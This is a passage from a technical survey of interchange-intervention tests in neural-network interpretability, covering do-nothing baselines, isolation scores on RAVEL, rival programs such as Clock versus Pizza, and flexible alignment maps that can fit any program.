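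Two of the scores exceed the ceiling. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put a network in a better state than its own run would. Another possibility is that the fitted map supplies part of the effect. To check for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) compare learned swaps with an unlearned swap that copies the source's entire state at the site. They cite a single learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a measure of how far the output moves towards the source's answer. Copying the whole state scores exactly 100% on that measure.

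Changing one part of a network's internal state can move the output further than replacing the whole input, because the other parts may push the output back. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, changing the last internal state along one learned direction moved the preference between two answers three times as far as replacing the whole input did. To a first approximation, the remaining directions must have moved it back by about twice the effect of replacing the whole input. Because IIA records only which answer won, much of this excess doesn't show up in the score.

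The whole-state comparison suits tests in which the program predicts the source's own answer. It would be the wrong reference for $u$, because copying the whole state also copies the source's $c$.

### When the site already holds the answer

Suppose the researcher is looking for $u$ but picks a site that holds the final answer $y$. Each swap there makes the network output the source's answer. The 64 pairs divide as follows.

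| | Prediction equals the source's answer | Prediction differs from the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output should stay the same | 31 | 21 |
| Output should change | 9 | 3 |

The useless site passes every pair in the top row. The site that holds the answer passes every pair in the left column, which is 40 pairs, or 62.5% of the total. On output-changing pairs it passes 9 out of 12, or 75%, so restricting the test to those pairs raises the score of a false match. Only pairs in the right column can show that the match is false.

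The base (True, True, False) and the source (True, False, True) both have the answer True. The program takes $u$ = False from the source and keeps $c$ = False from the base, so it predicts False. Intervening at the useless site or the answer site cannot produce False here. Only three pairs rule out both sites in this way, and an intervention that always forced the output to False would pass all three, so a careful report gives a separate score for each of the four cells.

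A test set can easily omit the exposing pairs by accident. If $c$ happens to be False in every test input, then $u$ and $y$ always have the same value, and the answer site scores 100% on all pairs, including the output-changing ones.

An early layer that holds only the raw inputs can pass in the same way, because copying all of the source's inputs also produces the source's answer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2-small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They fitted rotations for several programs that differ in what their intermediate variables add up. The program whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum, $X + Y + Z$, scored 100% at all 12 layers, including the first four, where they could still find the three numbers separately. They call this program the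 *trivial model* because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the sum.

The test is harder for the program that first computes $X + Y$. Its prediction matches the source's answer only when base and source have the same $Z$, which happens in one pair out of ten. Its do-nothing floor is 6.7%, the chance that $X + Y$ is the same in both. Tasks with many possible answers allow far fewer empty successes than true-or-false tasks do.

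### Isolation tests

A site may hold several variables, and a swap meant for one of them can change the others too. An isolation test checks for this by querying the network about the other variables after the same swap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* dataset for this purpose. It covers five types of entity. The largest type is cities, with 3,552 entries and six attributes for each: country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

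In one example from Huang and colleagues, the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher swaps the subspace for continent at the last token of the city's name, and the network should now answer "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap with the base "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The *Cause* score is the success rate on tests of the first kind, the *Iso* score is the success rate on tests of the second kind, and the *Disentangle* score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested each method on new entities and, separately, on new prompts.

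| Method, on Llama2-7B | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores also need a baseline. On inputs that the network answers correctly, a swap that had no effect would get an Iso score of 100% and a Cause score of at least 0, so its Disentangle score would be at least 50%. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The sparse autoencoder scored no higher than the baseline. DAS scored about 7 points above it, and multi-task DAS scored 10 to 16 points above it.

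DAS fell short because its training rewards only the Cause part. The subspace it found for continent also changed the timezone in 62% of swaps. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for disturbing other attributes, and this separated most of the attributes. The Cause score alone can also mislead about the site. For country, it was already fairly high at layer 8, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16.

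None of the five methods trained with labels could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the network itself may not keep these attributes separate. If so, the methods fail because the program uses two variables for what the network stores as one.

Country has remained difficult since. Mueller and colleagues (2025) reused the city data in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and all five of their methods scored lower on country than on continent or language. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried to change a city's language in Llama-3.2-3B. On all 100 test pairs, intervening on a single DAS direction in the last internal state moved the output further than replacing the entire input did. So a strong effect on the target attribute evidently doesn't show that the method has isolated it.

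### What an average hides

Even on well-chosen pairs, an IIA of 70% could mean that swaps sometimes fail for every kind of input, or that the program fits one kind of input perfectly and another not at all. Geiger and colleagues distinguished these cases in 2021 by drawing 1,000 examples, running all million ordered swaps, and joining two examples with a line if the swap succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every example was joined to every other. The program is an exact abstraction of the network on that group. A single failed swap with any member is enough to keep an example out.

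In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a four-step method for repairing a program. Their first test used the formula from above, $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$, with comparisons among six tokens as its inputs. For instance, $c$ is True if the second and fourth tokens are the same.

1. Choose a task that the network performs reliably, and keep the inputs it gets right. They trained GPT-2-small on the formula until it was correct on 99.7% of test inputs.
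2. Find a candidate site. They deliberately began with a program whose only variable is the answer $y$. DAS found a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt, as one would expect, and another at an earlier token in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.
3. Run the swaps between all pairs of inputs, join the pairs that succeed in both directions, and search for large groups with at least 98% of the possible joins. In the main group, $a$ AND $b$ was almost always False.
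4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. One classifier saw the truth values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and another saw sparse-autoencoder features from the site. Both worked on new inputs and they largely agreed.

The partition explains the score of 0.78, which is close to what a site holding only $c$ would get. When $a$ AND $b$ is False, the answer is $c$, so such a site can be mistaken for one that holds $y$. Over evenly spread inputs, it would score 52/64 on this test, or about 0.81, while an intervention that changes nothing would score 0.53.

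Li and colleagues then added $u = (a \text{ AND } b)$ to the program and searched again. They found a nearly perfect site for $u$ in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. When they partitioned the inputs at the weaker site, $a$ was always False in one group, so they split $u$ into $a$ and $b$ as well. They had now recovered the whole formula, having started with only the answer.

In the first round, the second group's high IIA shows very little about what the site holds. In that group, $a$ AND $b$ is always True, so every answer is True and no swap within the group should change it. The useful evidence is the success within the first group, where answers vary, and the failures between the two groups.

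The next test used a known weakness in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the network finds the answer by using the matching statement's position in the list. Copying the full activation at the last token in layer 15 gave successful swaps in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The partition showed that the hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position separately.

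A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs on which IIA was 90%. For one that used sparse-autoencoder features, IIA was 98%. The position classifier is still more useful for stating a claim, because it limits the program to statements near the ends of the list, a condition that a reader can check.

The third test used the RAVEL cities again, with multi-task DAS fitted to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA on new data was 14.3%. The partition produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The 98% isn't evidence that it represents English or Spanish either, because a swap between two cities in the same group should leave the language unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would also succeed.

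In 2021, Geiger and colleagues guarded against empty groups by requiring each group to have at least one successful swap that changed the output. Li and colleagues' algorithm requires only a minimum size and a minimum density of joins. Anyone who partitions inputs should recalculate the do-nothing floor within each group, because a search for inputs that swap well tends to find inputs whose swaps change nothing.

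### Several programs for one network

When no single program fits all the inputs, a researcher can assign different programs to different sets of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues tried this with their adding network because every nontrivial program had an intermediate score between layers 4 and 11. The network seemed to have added two of the numbers for some inputs but not yet for others.

Their *combined model* divides the inputs into regions and uses a different program in each. It might, for example, add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, and $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6. To find the regions, they set a minimum IIA, assign each program in turn the largest set of inputs on which it meets that minimum, and leave the rest to the trivial model. The *strength* of the hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial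 model gives a perfect IIA but a strength of zero.

In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than single programs did when the required IIA was 90% or higher. The difference is clearer in a second task, in which GPT-2-small evaluates 64 logical expressions such as NOT(X AND NOT Y). With a required IIA of 100% in layer 10, no single program covered more than half of the inputs. Combining a program that stores whether X has a NOT in front of it with one that stores X after applying that NOT covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

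A useless site would get some of this coverage anyway. Half of the 64 expressions have no NOT in front of X. In a swap between two of these, the first program replaces a value with itself, so a useless site would pass every time and cover 50%. Of the other 32 expressions, 16 share the same value of X after the NOT, and a useless site would pass on those under the second program. That makes 48 of 64, the reported 75%, so this figure alone is no evidence that GPT-2 uses either variable. The 88% is 8 inputs more than a useless site would cover.

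The same caution applies to low thresholds. Every program covered all the inputs once the required IIA fell to 80%, but leaving the network's activations unchanged already scores about 75% for most of these variables. The combined scores also leave out swaps between inputs in different regions, and failures on such swaps revealed the missing variable in the work by Li and colleagues. A combined model is more convincing if the researcher can describe its regions in advance, or at least confirm them on new inputs.

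### Testing only the inputs that the network gets right

Most of these studies discard inputs that the network answers wrongly. Li and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a failed swap should then reflect a fault in the hypothesis rather than a mistake by the network. The filter also raises the maximum score to 100%, which makes scores easier to compare.

The filter narrows the claim, though. A high score now supports only the claim that the network runs this program on inputs it answers correctly, and the network may do something else on the rest. If a network is right 85% of the time, as Alpaca was, and the researcher draws base and source independently, the filter removes about 28% of the pairs.

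Wu and colleagues tested the discarded inputs, which Alpaca got wrong. For the program that compares the price with both bounds, the best IIA was 0.86 on all inputs, 0.88 on those that Alpaca got right, and 0.71 on 1,000 that it got wrong. Because 0.71 is far above Alpaca's accuracy on those 1,000 inputs, which is 0 by construction, they suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the answer.

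However, zero is too low a floor for this comparison. On a yes-or-no task, a network that gets the base input wrong gives the opposite of the correct answer. If the swap should reverse the correct answer, that mistake matches the prediction even when the swap has no effect. The floor on wrongly answered inputs is therefore the share of pairs whose swap should change the output. If that share was about one half, as the floor of 0.50 on the full test suggests, a score of 0.71 gives some support for a shared mechanism, but much less than it would if the floor were zero.

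The filter seems to matter less when fitting the map. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), dropping it from training lowered the score from 90.24% to 89.34% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Shuffling the source-base pairings in training lowered scores by 0.07 to 1.34 points. Researchers can therefore be fairly relaxed about which pairs they use for fitting, but they still need to be strict about the test pairs.

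A network's errors can also help choose between programs. All four programs for the price task give the correct answer on every input, so none of them can explain the 15% of inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% even for an inaccurate network if the program explains the network's mistakes. A program that correctly predicts which prices Alpaca will misjudge, and how a swap will affect those errors, would pass a test that the filter normally removes.

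## Excluding rival programs

High interchange-intervention accuracy for one program does not show that other programs would score lower. To find out, a researcher has to write down the other programs and test them the same way.

Take the formula from the previous section, and call the program that computes it P:

$$u = (a \text{ AND } b), \qquad y = (u \text{ OR } c)$$

Another program, Q, has different intermediate variables:

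$$p = (a \text{ OR } c), \qquad q = (b \text{ OR } c), \qquad y = (p \text{ AND } q)$$

P and Q give the same answer on all eight inputs but compute it differently. Q never computes $a$ AND $b$, and P never computes $a$ OR $c$.

Suppose that a network runs Q, and a researcher who thinks it runs P tests the site of $p$ as though it held $u$. After each swap, the network combines the source's $p$ with the base's $q$, whereas P combines the source's $u$ with the base's $c$. The network's output matches P's prediction on 44 of the 64 ordered pairs (69%), but on only 4 of the 12 pairs where P predicts a change of output.

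A score of 69% shouldn't convince anyone here, because a site with no influence would score 81% (the do-nothing floor) on the same pairs. Less balanced inputs make the mistake harder to notice. If $c$ is true in nine inputs out of ten, while $a$ and $b$ are still true half the time, the same network and site match P on about 91% of pairs.

### Swaps on which the programs disagree

With 1 for True and 0 for False, P and Q predict different outputs for the base (0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 0, 1). One of them must therefore be wrong about this swap, whatever the network does. P takes $u = 0$ from the source and keeps $c = 0$ from the base, so it predicts 0. Q takes $p = 1$ from the source and keeps $q = 1$ from the base, so it predicts 1.

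P and Q disagree on 20 of the 64 pairs:

| Base | Source | P predicts | Q predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with c = 1 | (0,0,0) or (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| (0,1,0) or (1,1,0) | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,0) or (1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| (0,0,0) or (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) or (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The other 44 pairs cannot help anyone choose between them. Let $d$ be the share of test pairs on which the programs disagree, and let $w$ be the share of those on which the network does what P predicts. Because the output has only two values, the network does what Q predicts on the rest, so

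$$\mathrm{IIA}_P - \mathrm{IIA}_Q = d\,(2w - 1)$$

If two programs predict different outputs on a fraction $d$ of the test pairs, their interchange-intervention accuracies can differ by at most $d$. For example, if they disagree on 2% of the pairs and the network runs one of them exactly, the other still scores 98%. The limit also holds when there are more than two possible outputs, although the network may then match neither program on some pairs where they disagree. To distinguish rival programs, researchers can work out where they disagree before running the test, include plenty of those pairs, and report the accuracy on them separately.

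Some of the 20 pairs are more useful than others. For the pair worked out above, a site with no influence would also give 0, and a site that holds the final answer would also give 1. A better test of P uses the base (1, 1, 0) with the source (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1), because P predicts 0, while Q, a site with no influence and a site that holds the final answer would all give 1. The corresponding test for Q uses the base (0, 1, 0) with the source (1, 0, 0), where only Q predicts 1.

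The formula applies when researchers test both programs at the same site with the same alignment map. In practice, researchers usually fit a separate map for each program. The comparison is then fair only if they give every program the same choice of sites, number of dimensions and amount of training.

Li and colleagues considered these same two programs and conclude from their nearly perfect site for $a$ AND $b$ that GPT-2-small runs P. Their result is good evidence that the network can be controlled through $u$, but it doesn't fully exclude Q, since a network with a site for $u$ could also compute $p$ and $q$ elsewhere. The direct test would be to search for $p$ and $q$ in the same way and compare all the candidates on pairs where P and Q disagree.

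### How many programs can pass

This check requires a list of rival programs. Nobody has a systematic way to make one, so researchers propose a few by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how many rivals researchers might be missing. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

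They started from programs, tried every way of pairing a program's variables with sets of neurons, and kept the pairings with an IIA of 100%. They also started from the network and looked for every *circuit*, a subset of neurons and connections that still computes XOR when it runs alone. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates so that the activations always agreed with the gates.

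| Network | Perfect pairings (IIA of 100%) | Circuits and their readings |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, main example | 159, for the 2 programs tried | 85 circuits, 45,543 readings |
| XOR, another network of the same size | 12, for 4 of 56 programs | 59 circuits, 114,230 readings |
| Median, hidden layers of 2 neurons | 8 | 38 readings |
| Median, hidden layers of 5 neurons | 3,700 | 910,000 readings |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect pairing, and none had exactly one reading. The medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing, and the counts of readings are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits. The pairings used plain sets of neurons rather than learned rotations, so the freedom of a fitted map cannot explain why there are so many pairings.

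The totals overstate the conflict, however, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if their programs differ or if they place the same program in different neurons. Explanations that count as different can be nearly the same, as the four programs that passed in the other XOR network show. One computes "A or B, and not both", and another computes "not (both or neither)". The neuron that carries "A or B" in the first carries "neither" in the second, which is the same information with True and False exchanged. A swap copies the neuron's value whatever we call it, so no interchange intervention could distinguish these two programs, and they are equivalent descriptions of the network. The remaining two programs are related in the same way. Both compute XOR and then redundantly combine the result with "A or B" again.

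The test rejected 52 of the 56 programs. In all four that passed, the network first computes the AND and the OR of its inputs, but the test did not settle which of two neurons carries the OR. This result is much better for IIA than the count alone suggests. Across networks with three neurons per hidden layer, an average of 2.7 programs passed. The search that started from circuits did far worse, with an average of about 107,000 readings per network.

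Méloux and colleagues also looked for conditions that reduce the number of explanations. Training one network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, up to about four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of programs. Adding noise to the inputs during training did not change the number of perfect pairings. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

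It is less clear whether the problem persists in large networks. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final part. But that part again had only three neurons per layer, and they counted circuits rather than programs that pass an interchange test. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why, which seems reasonable.

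### Does there have to be one right program?

Méloux and colleagues don't assume that there must be a single correct explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and change what the network does, and several explanations may meet that standard. They cite a dispute over whether DAS can join unrelated directions. Defenders of DAS replied that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues also mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

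They consider whether those who want a single explanation could choose the simplest candidate, but doubt that this would be enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not pick out one explanation, and an extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss an entirely different program. They find two other approaches more promising. One is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for anything it omits. The other is to test explanations against several independent criteria at once.

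How much a rival program's high score matters depends on the claim. Several programs can support control claims about one network without contradiction, because each gives a researcher a different set of variables to manipulate. Use claims conflict more directly. If someone claims that the network's ordinary answer depends on a stored value of $a$ AND $b$, a perfect score for a program without that variable is a reason to investigate further.

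### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned this task and described its method, now known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues later trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, the Pizza.

Both methods begin by placing each number on a circle, with number $t$ at the angle $wt$. From there they diverge.

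- The Clock adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, as in the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
- The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line.

On a twelve-hour face, the pairs (1, 3), (12, 4) and (2, 2) all have the sum 4, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza is weak on pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. For example, 5 and 11 add to 4, while 1 and 7 add to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

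This weakness distinguishes the methods even in networks that never make a mistake. A network gives every candidate answer $c$ a number, its *logit*, and chooses the answer with the highest. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the methods imply these logits on a single circle:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big| \, \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, so a network that uses the Pizza should be less confident about those pairs. A network that uses the Clock should be equally confident about all pairs.

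Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to a constant. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions, and it can carry out the multiplication that the Clock needs. The constant-attention network's confidence depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock might have taken it for a good but imperfect account.

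"The Clock and the Pizza" also measures how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The Pizza treats the two inputs alike, so the responses should be the same for both. Their similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention but only 33% in the network with ordinary attention, so the Pizza alone cannot explain how the second network works.

Interchange-intervention accuracy would not capture any of this evidence if it recorded only the winning answer, because both networks always choose the right one. When rival programs differ in how strongly they favour an answer, the comparison has to use the logits.

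Gradually changing attention from constant to ordinary moved networks fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. The transition came later in wider networks, and some networks near it may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks used neither, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Excluding the Clock would therefore not have shown that a network used the Pizza, and most of the other methods have not yet been described.

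### Three accounts of the same networks

A longer dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. The input is two rearrangements of five objects, and the correct output is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Three groups of researchers have studied networks with one hidden layer on this task, and each describes the mechanism differently.

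In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network stores each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. In one of their networks, the matrices accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in both the input weights and the output weights, but only 59% of the variance in the logits. For simpler tasks like modular addition, they accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the logits.

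In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. On their account, each neuron tracks one fact about the answer, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. One permutation moves object 1 to some place $j$, and the other moves whatever is in some place $k$ to place 5, so object 1 reaches place 5 exactly when $j = k$. The neuron adds a number that stands for $j$ to a number that stands for $k$, and training has set these numbers so that they cancel when $j = k$. A nonzero sum therefore rules out every answer that puts object 1 in place 5. There are 25 such facts, and together they identify the permutation. The permutations that share such a fact form a *coset*.

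Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fits their coset account equally well. The logits follow the pattern the matrix account predicts, but they would also follow it if the network counted how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer.

They then altered the network to test their account's predictions. Reversing the sign of one permutation's numbers should stop them cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. ReLU discards negative sums and with them half the information about whether two places match. Replacing it with the absolute value, which keeps that information, should improve the network, and the loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They see no reason in the matrix account to expect this improvement.

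These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to confirm it, because networks with other mechanisms pass too. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

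Their own account builds on both predecessors. The network does use the matrices, but in each part of the mechanism they only rearrange a small set of vectors. In the most common case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation of the objects rearranges them. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, 25 in all. This also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but could not explain. The smallest set of vectors for the rarer type has ten members, so that type needs 100 neurons.

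### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wanted a test that a vague or incomplete explanation would fail, so they turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that works exactly as described.
2. For each input, work out by how much the idealized network prefers the right answer to every other answer.
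3. Work out an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than that limit. On these the real network must be right.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. A false explanation produces an idealized network that is far from the real one, so the limit in step 3 is large and the proof covers few inputs. An explanation also has to save work, since anyone can establish the accuracy by running all 14,400 inputs. The account with sets of vectors does this because it implies that the idealized network treats all inputs alike, so one run is enough to check them all.

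They trained 100 networks and applied three methods to each.

| Method | Mean proved accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The proved accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Many of the networks that failed depart from the researchers' explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors have no neuron. The proofs therefore exposed gaps in the explanation that the researchers had not noticed, even though all 100 networks fit the earlier descriptions of individual neurons.

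A high bound is strong evidence, because the proof would fail unless the weights had the structure that the explanation describes. A bound of zero is much harder to interpret, because it may result from how the informal explanation was translated into a proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues allow that their translation of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore regard proofs and interventions as complementary, since a successful proof strongly supports an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against one. So far the method has worked only on very small networks, in which running every input takes about two seconds anyway.

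### When two programs can both be true

Two programs that both score well may be the same program in different notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the XOR programs that differ only in swapping True and False are equivalent, but P and Q are not, because a network can store $a$ AND $b$ without computing $a$ OR $c$.

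How strict the definition is depends on what counts as implementing a program. If we allow every one-to-one re-description of a network, Putnam's problem returns, and under mild conditions all programs for the same task become equivalent. The definition does distinguish P from Q if we allow only rotations or plain sets of neurons.

Sun and Toneva use it to test whether two networks run the same program, without specifying that program. They first make variants of each network by altering parts that are irrelevant to the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The networks' *congruity* is 0 if their own variants are always closer, and 1 if there is no difference on average.

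To calibrate the measure, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count. They built 100 networks for each program, each at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count.

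Sun and Toneva then compared language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, although two Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected. The method requires specifying in advance which parts of a network do not matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies, so any error in it would carry over into the comparison.

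Two programs can also both be true of a network because one is a coarser description of the other, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. The two programs that reached the ceiling on Alpaca's price task are related this way, since the second only adds a variable for the upper bound, so their high scores don't conflict. "Find the angle of the sum, then read off the number" is likewise true of both the Clock and the Pizza. A high score for that program would be correct, but it would leave open the more interesting question of which of the two the network runs.

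A network may also run two programs side by side. Suppose that one part of a network runs P, another part runs Q, and the network outputs 1 only if both parts give 1. If we swap $u$, the part that runs P responds correctly, but the part that runs Q is unaffected. The swap can therefore turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. P fails on the six pairs for which it predicts a change from 0 to 1 and succeeds on the other 58, so its IIA is 90.6%. If we test Q by swapping $p$ at its own site, Q also fails on six pairs and scores 90.6%.

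Each program then correctly describes only part of the network. The average score doesn't show this, but the direction of the failures does. A researcher can confirm it by fixing the answer of one part at 1 and repeating the swaps in the other, which should raise the score to 100%. Zhong and colleagues found a milder form of this arrangement in their Pizza network, which runs several copies of the method on different circles. The network was right on 33% of inputs with one circle and 91% with three, because the circles do poorly on different pairs.

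Programs conflict when they predict different outputs for the same swap at the same site, as P and Q do on 20 pairs, or when one of them requires a step that the network does not perform. In the dispute over permutations, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described the individual neurons correctly. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that a neuron fits their own description if and only if it fits both earlier ones. But the earlier groups also made conflicting claims about how the neurons work together, disagreeing on whether the network multiplies matrices.

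## Limiting what the alignment map can do

Comparing rival programs is informative only if the alignment map can fail to match a program to the network. A flexible enough map never fails, because it can carry out whatever steps the network leaves out. This happened on a small scale in the circuit $M^*$, where translating back from the program's variables performed the program's last step. A map trained by gradient descent can do the same, and the score does not show whether it has.

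### A map that stores the answers

The formula $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$ has eight possible inputs. Suppose a network answers all of them correctly, and its activations at some site are different for each input. We can then build a perfect alignment map for program P, which stores $u = (a \text{ AND } b)$, no matter how the network actually works.

1. Re-describe the activations for input $i$ as the pair $(i, i)$.
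2. Declare that the first coordinate is $u$, and match the second to nothing.
3. Swap the first coordinate. With base $i$ and source $j$, the result is $(j, i)$.
4. Translate $(j, i)$ back into activations. No input produces this pair when $i$ and $j$ differ, so we can choose any activations we like. We choose some that make the network give the output P predicts, and use different ones for each pair. There are plenty, because a small enough change to the activations leaves a clear answer as it was.

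This covers 56 of the 64 swaps. In the other eight, the base and source are the same input, so the network gives its usual correct answer. IIA over all 64 swaps is therefore 100%.

The same method works for the rival program Q. To "find" Q in the network, we only have to store activations that lead to the other output for the 20 pairs on which the programs disagree. The map is a lookup table with an entry for every swap. Each entry already determines the answer, and the network only decodes it.

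### Any network, any program

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map like this exists very generally. Their theorem has five assumptions.

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. All possible texts qualify, and so do all digital images of a given size.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
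3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some activations at that layer would make it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network has room for the program. It must be possible to give each program variable its own neuron, in the order in which the program computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, any program that solves the task is an exact abstraction of the network under interchange interventions, given a suitable invertible map in each layer.

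The proof repeats the lookup construction layer by layer. Each coordinate of the re-described layer carries a code that identifies the entire state of the network. There are enough codes because the possible states are countable and the real numbers are not. A swap produces a combination of codes that never occurs without intervention. The codes still determine what the program should output, so the map can send the combination to activations that produce that output. Any such activations are surrounded by a region that gives the same output, so unused ones are always available and the map stays invertible.

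Most of the assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if its activations are exact, unrounded real numbers. The third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The first fails for the hierarchical-equality network, whose inputs are vectors of real numbers, so experiments on it test the idea slightly outside the conditions the theorem covers.

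The fifth assumption affects the score less than one might expect. In the lookup construction, the network's own answers count only when base and source are the same input, which is true of $N$ of the $N^2$ pairs for $N$ inputs. Even a network that got every input wrong could therefore reach an IIA of $1 - 1/N$, which is 87.5% for eight inputs and 99.9% for a thousand. It would fail the exact definition of abstraction, but the failure would be hard to notice from the average. The theorem doesn't cover networks that cannot do the task, though the construction suggests they should score well too.

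### Training flexible maps

A map can exist without anyone being able to learn it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of three kinds. The *identity map* leaves the neurons as they are, and a search assigns neurons to each variable one at a time. The *linear map* is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), as in DAS. The third kind is a reversible network, or *RevNet*, which can bend the activation space. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves and adds to each half a learned function of the other:

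$$x_1' = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad x_2' = x_2 + G(x_1')$$

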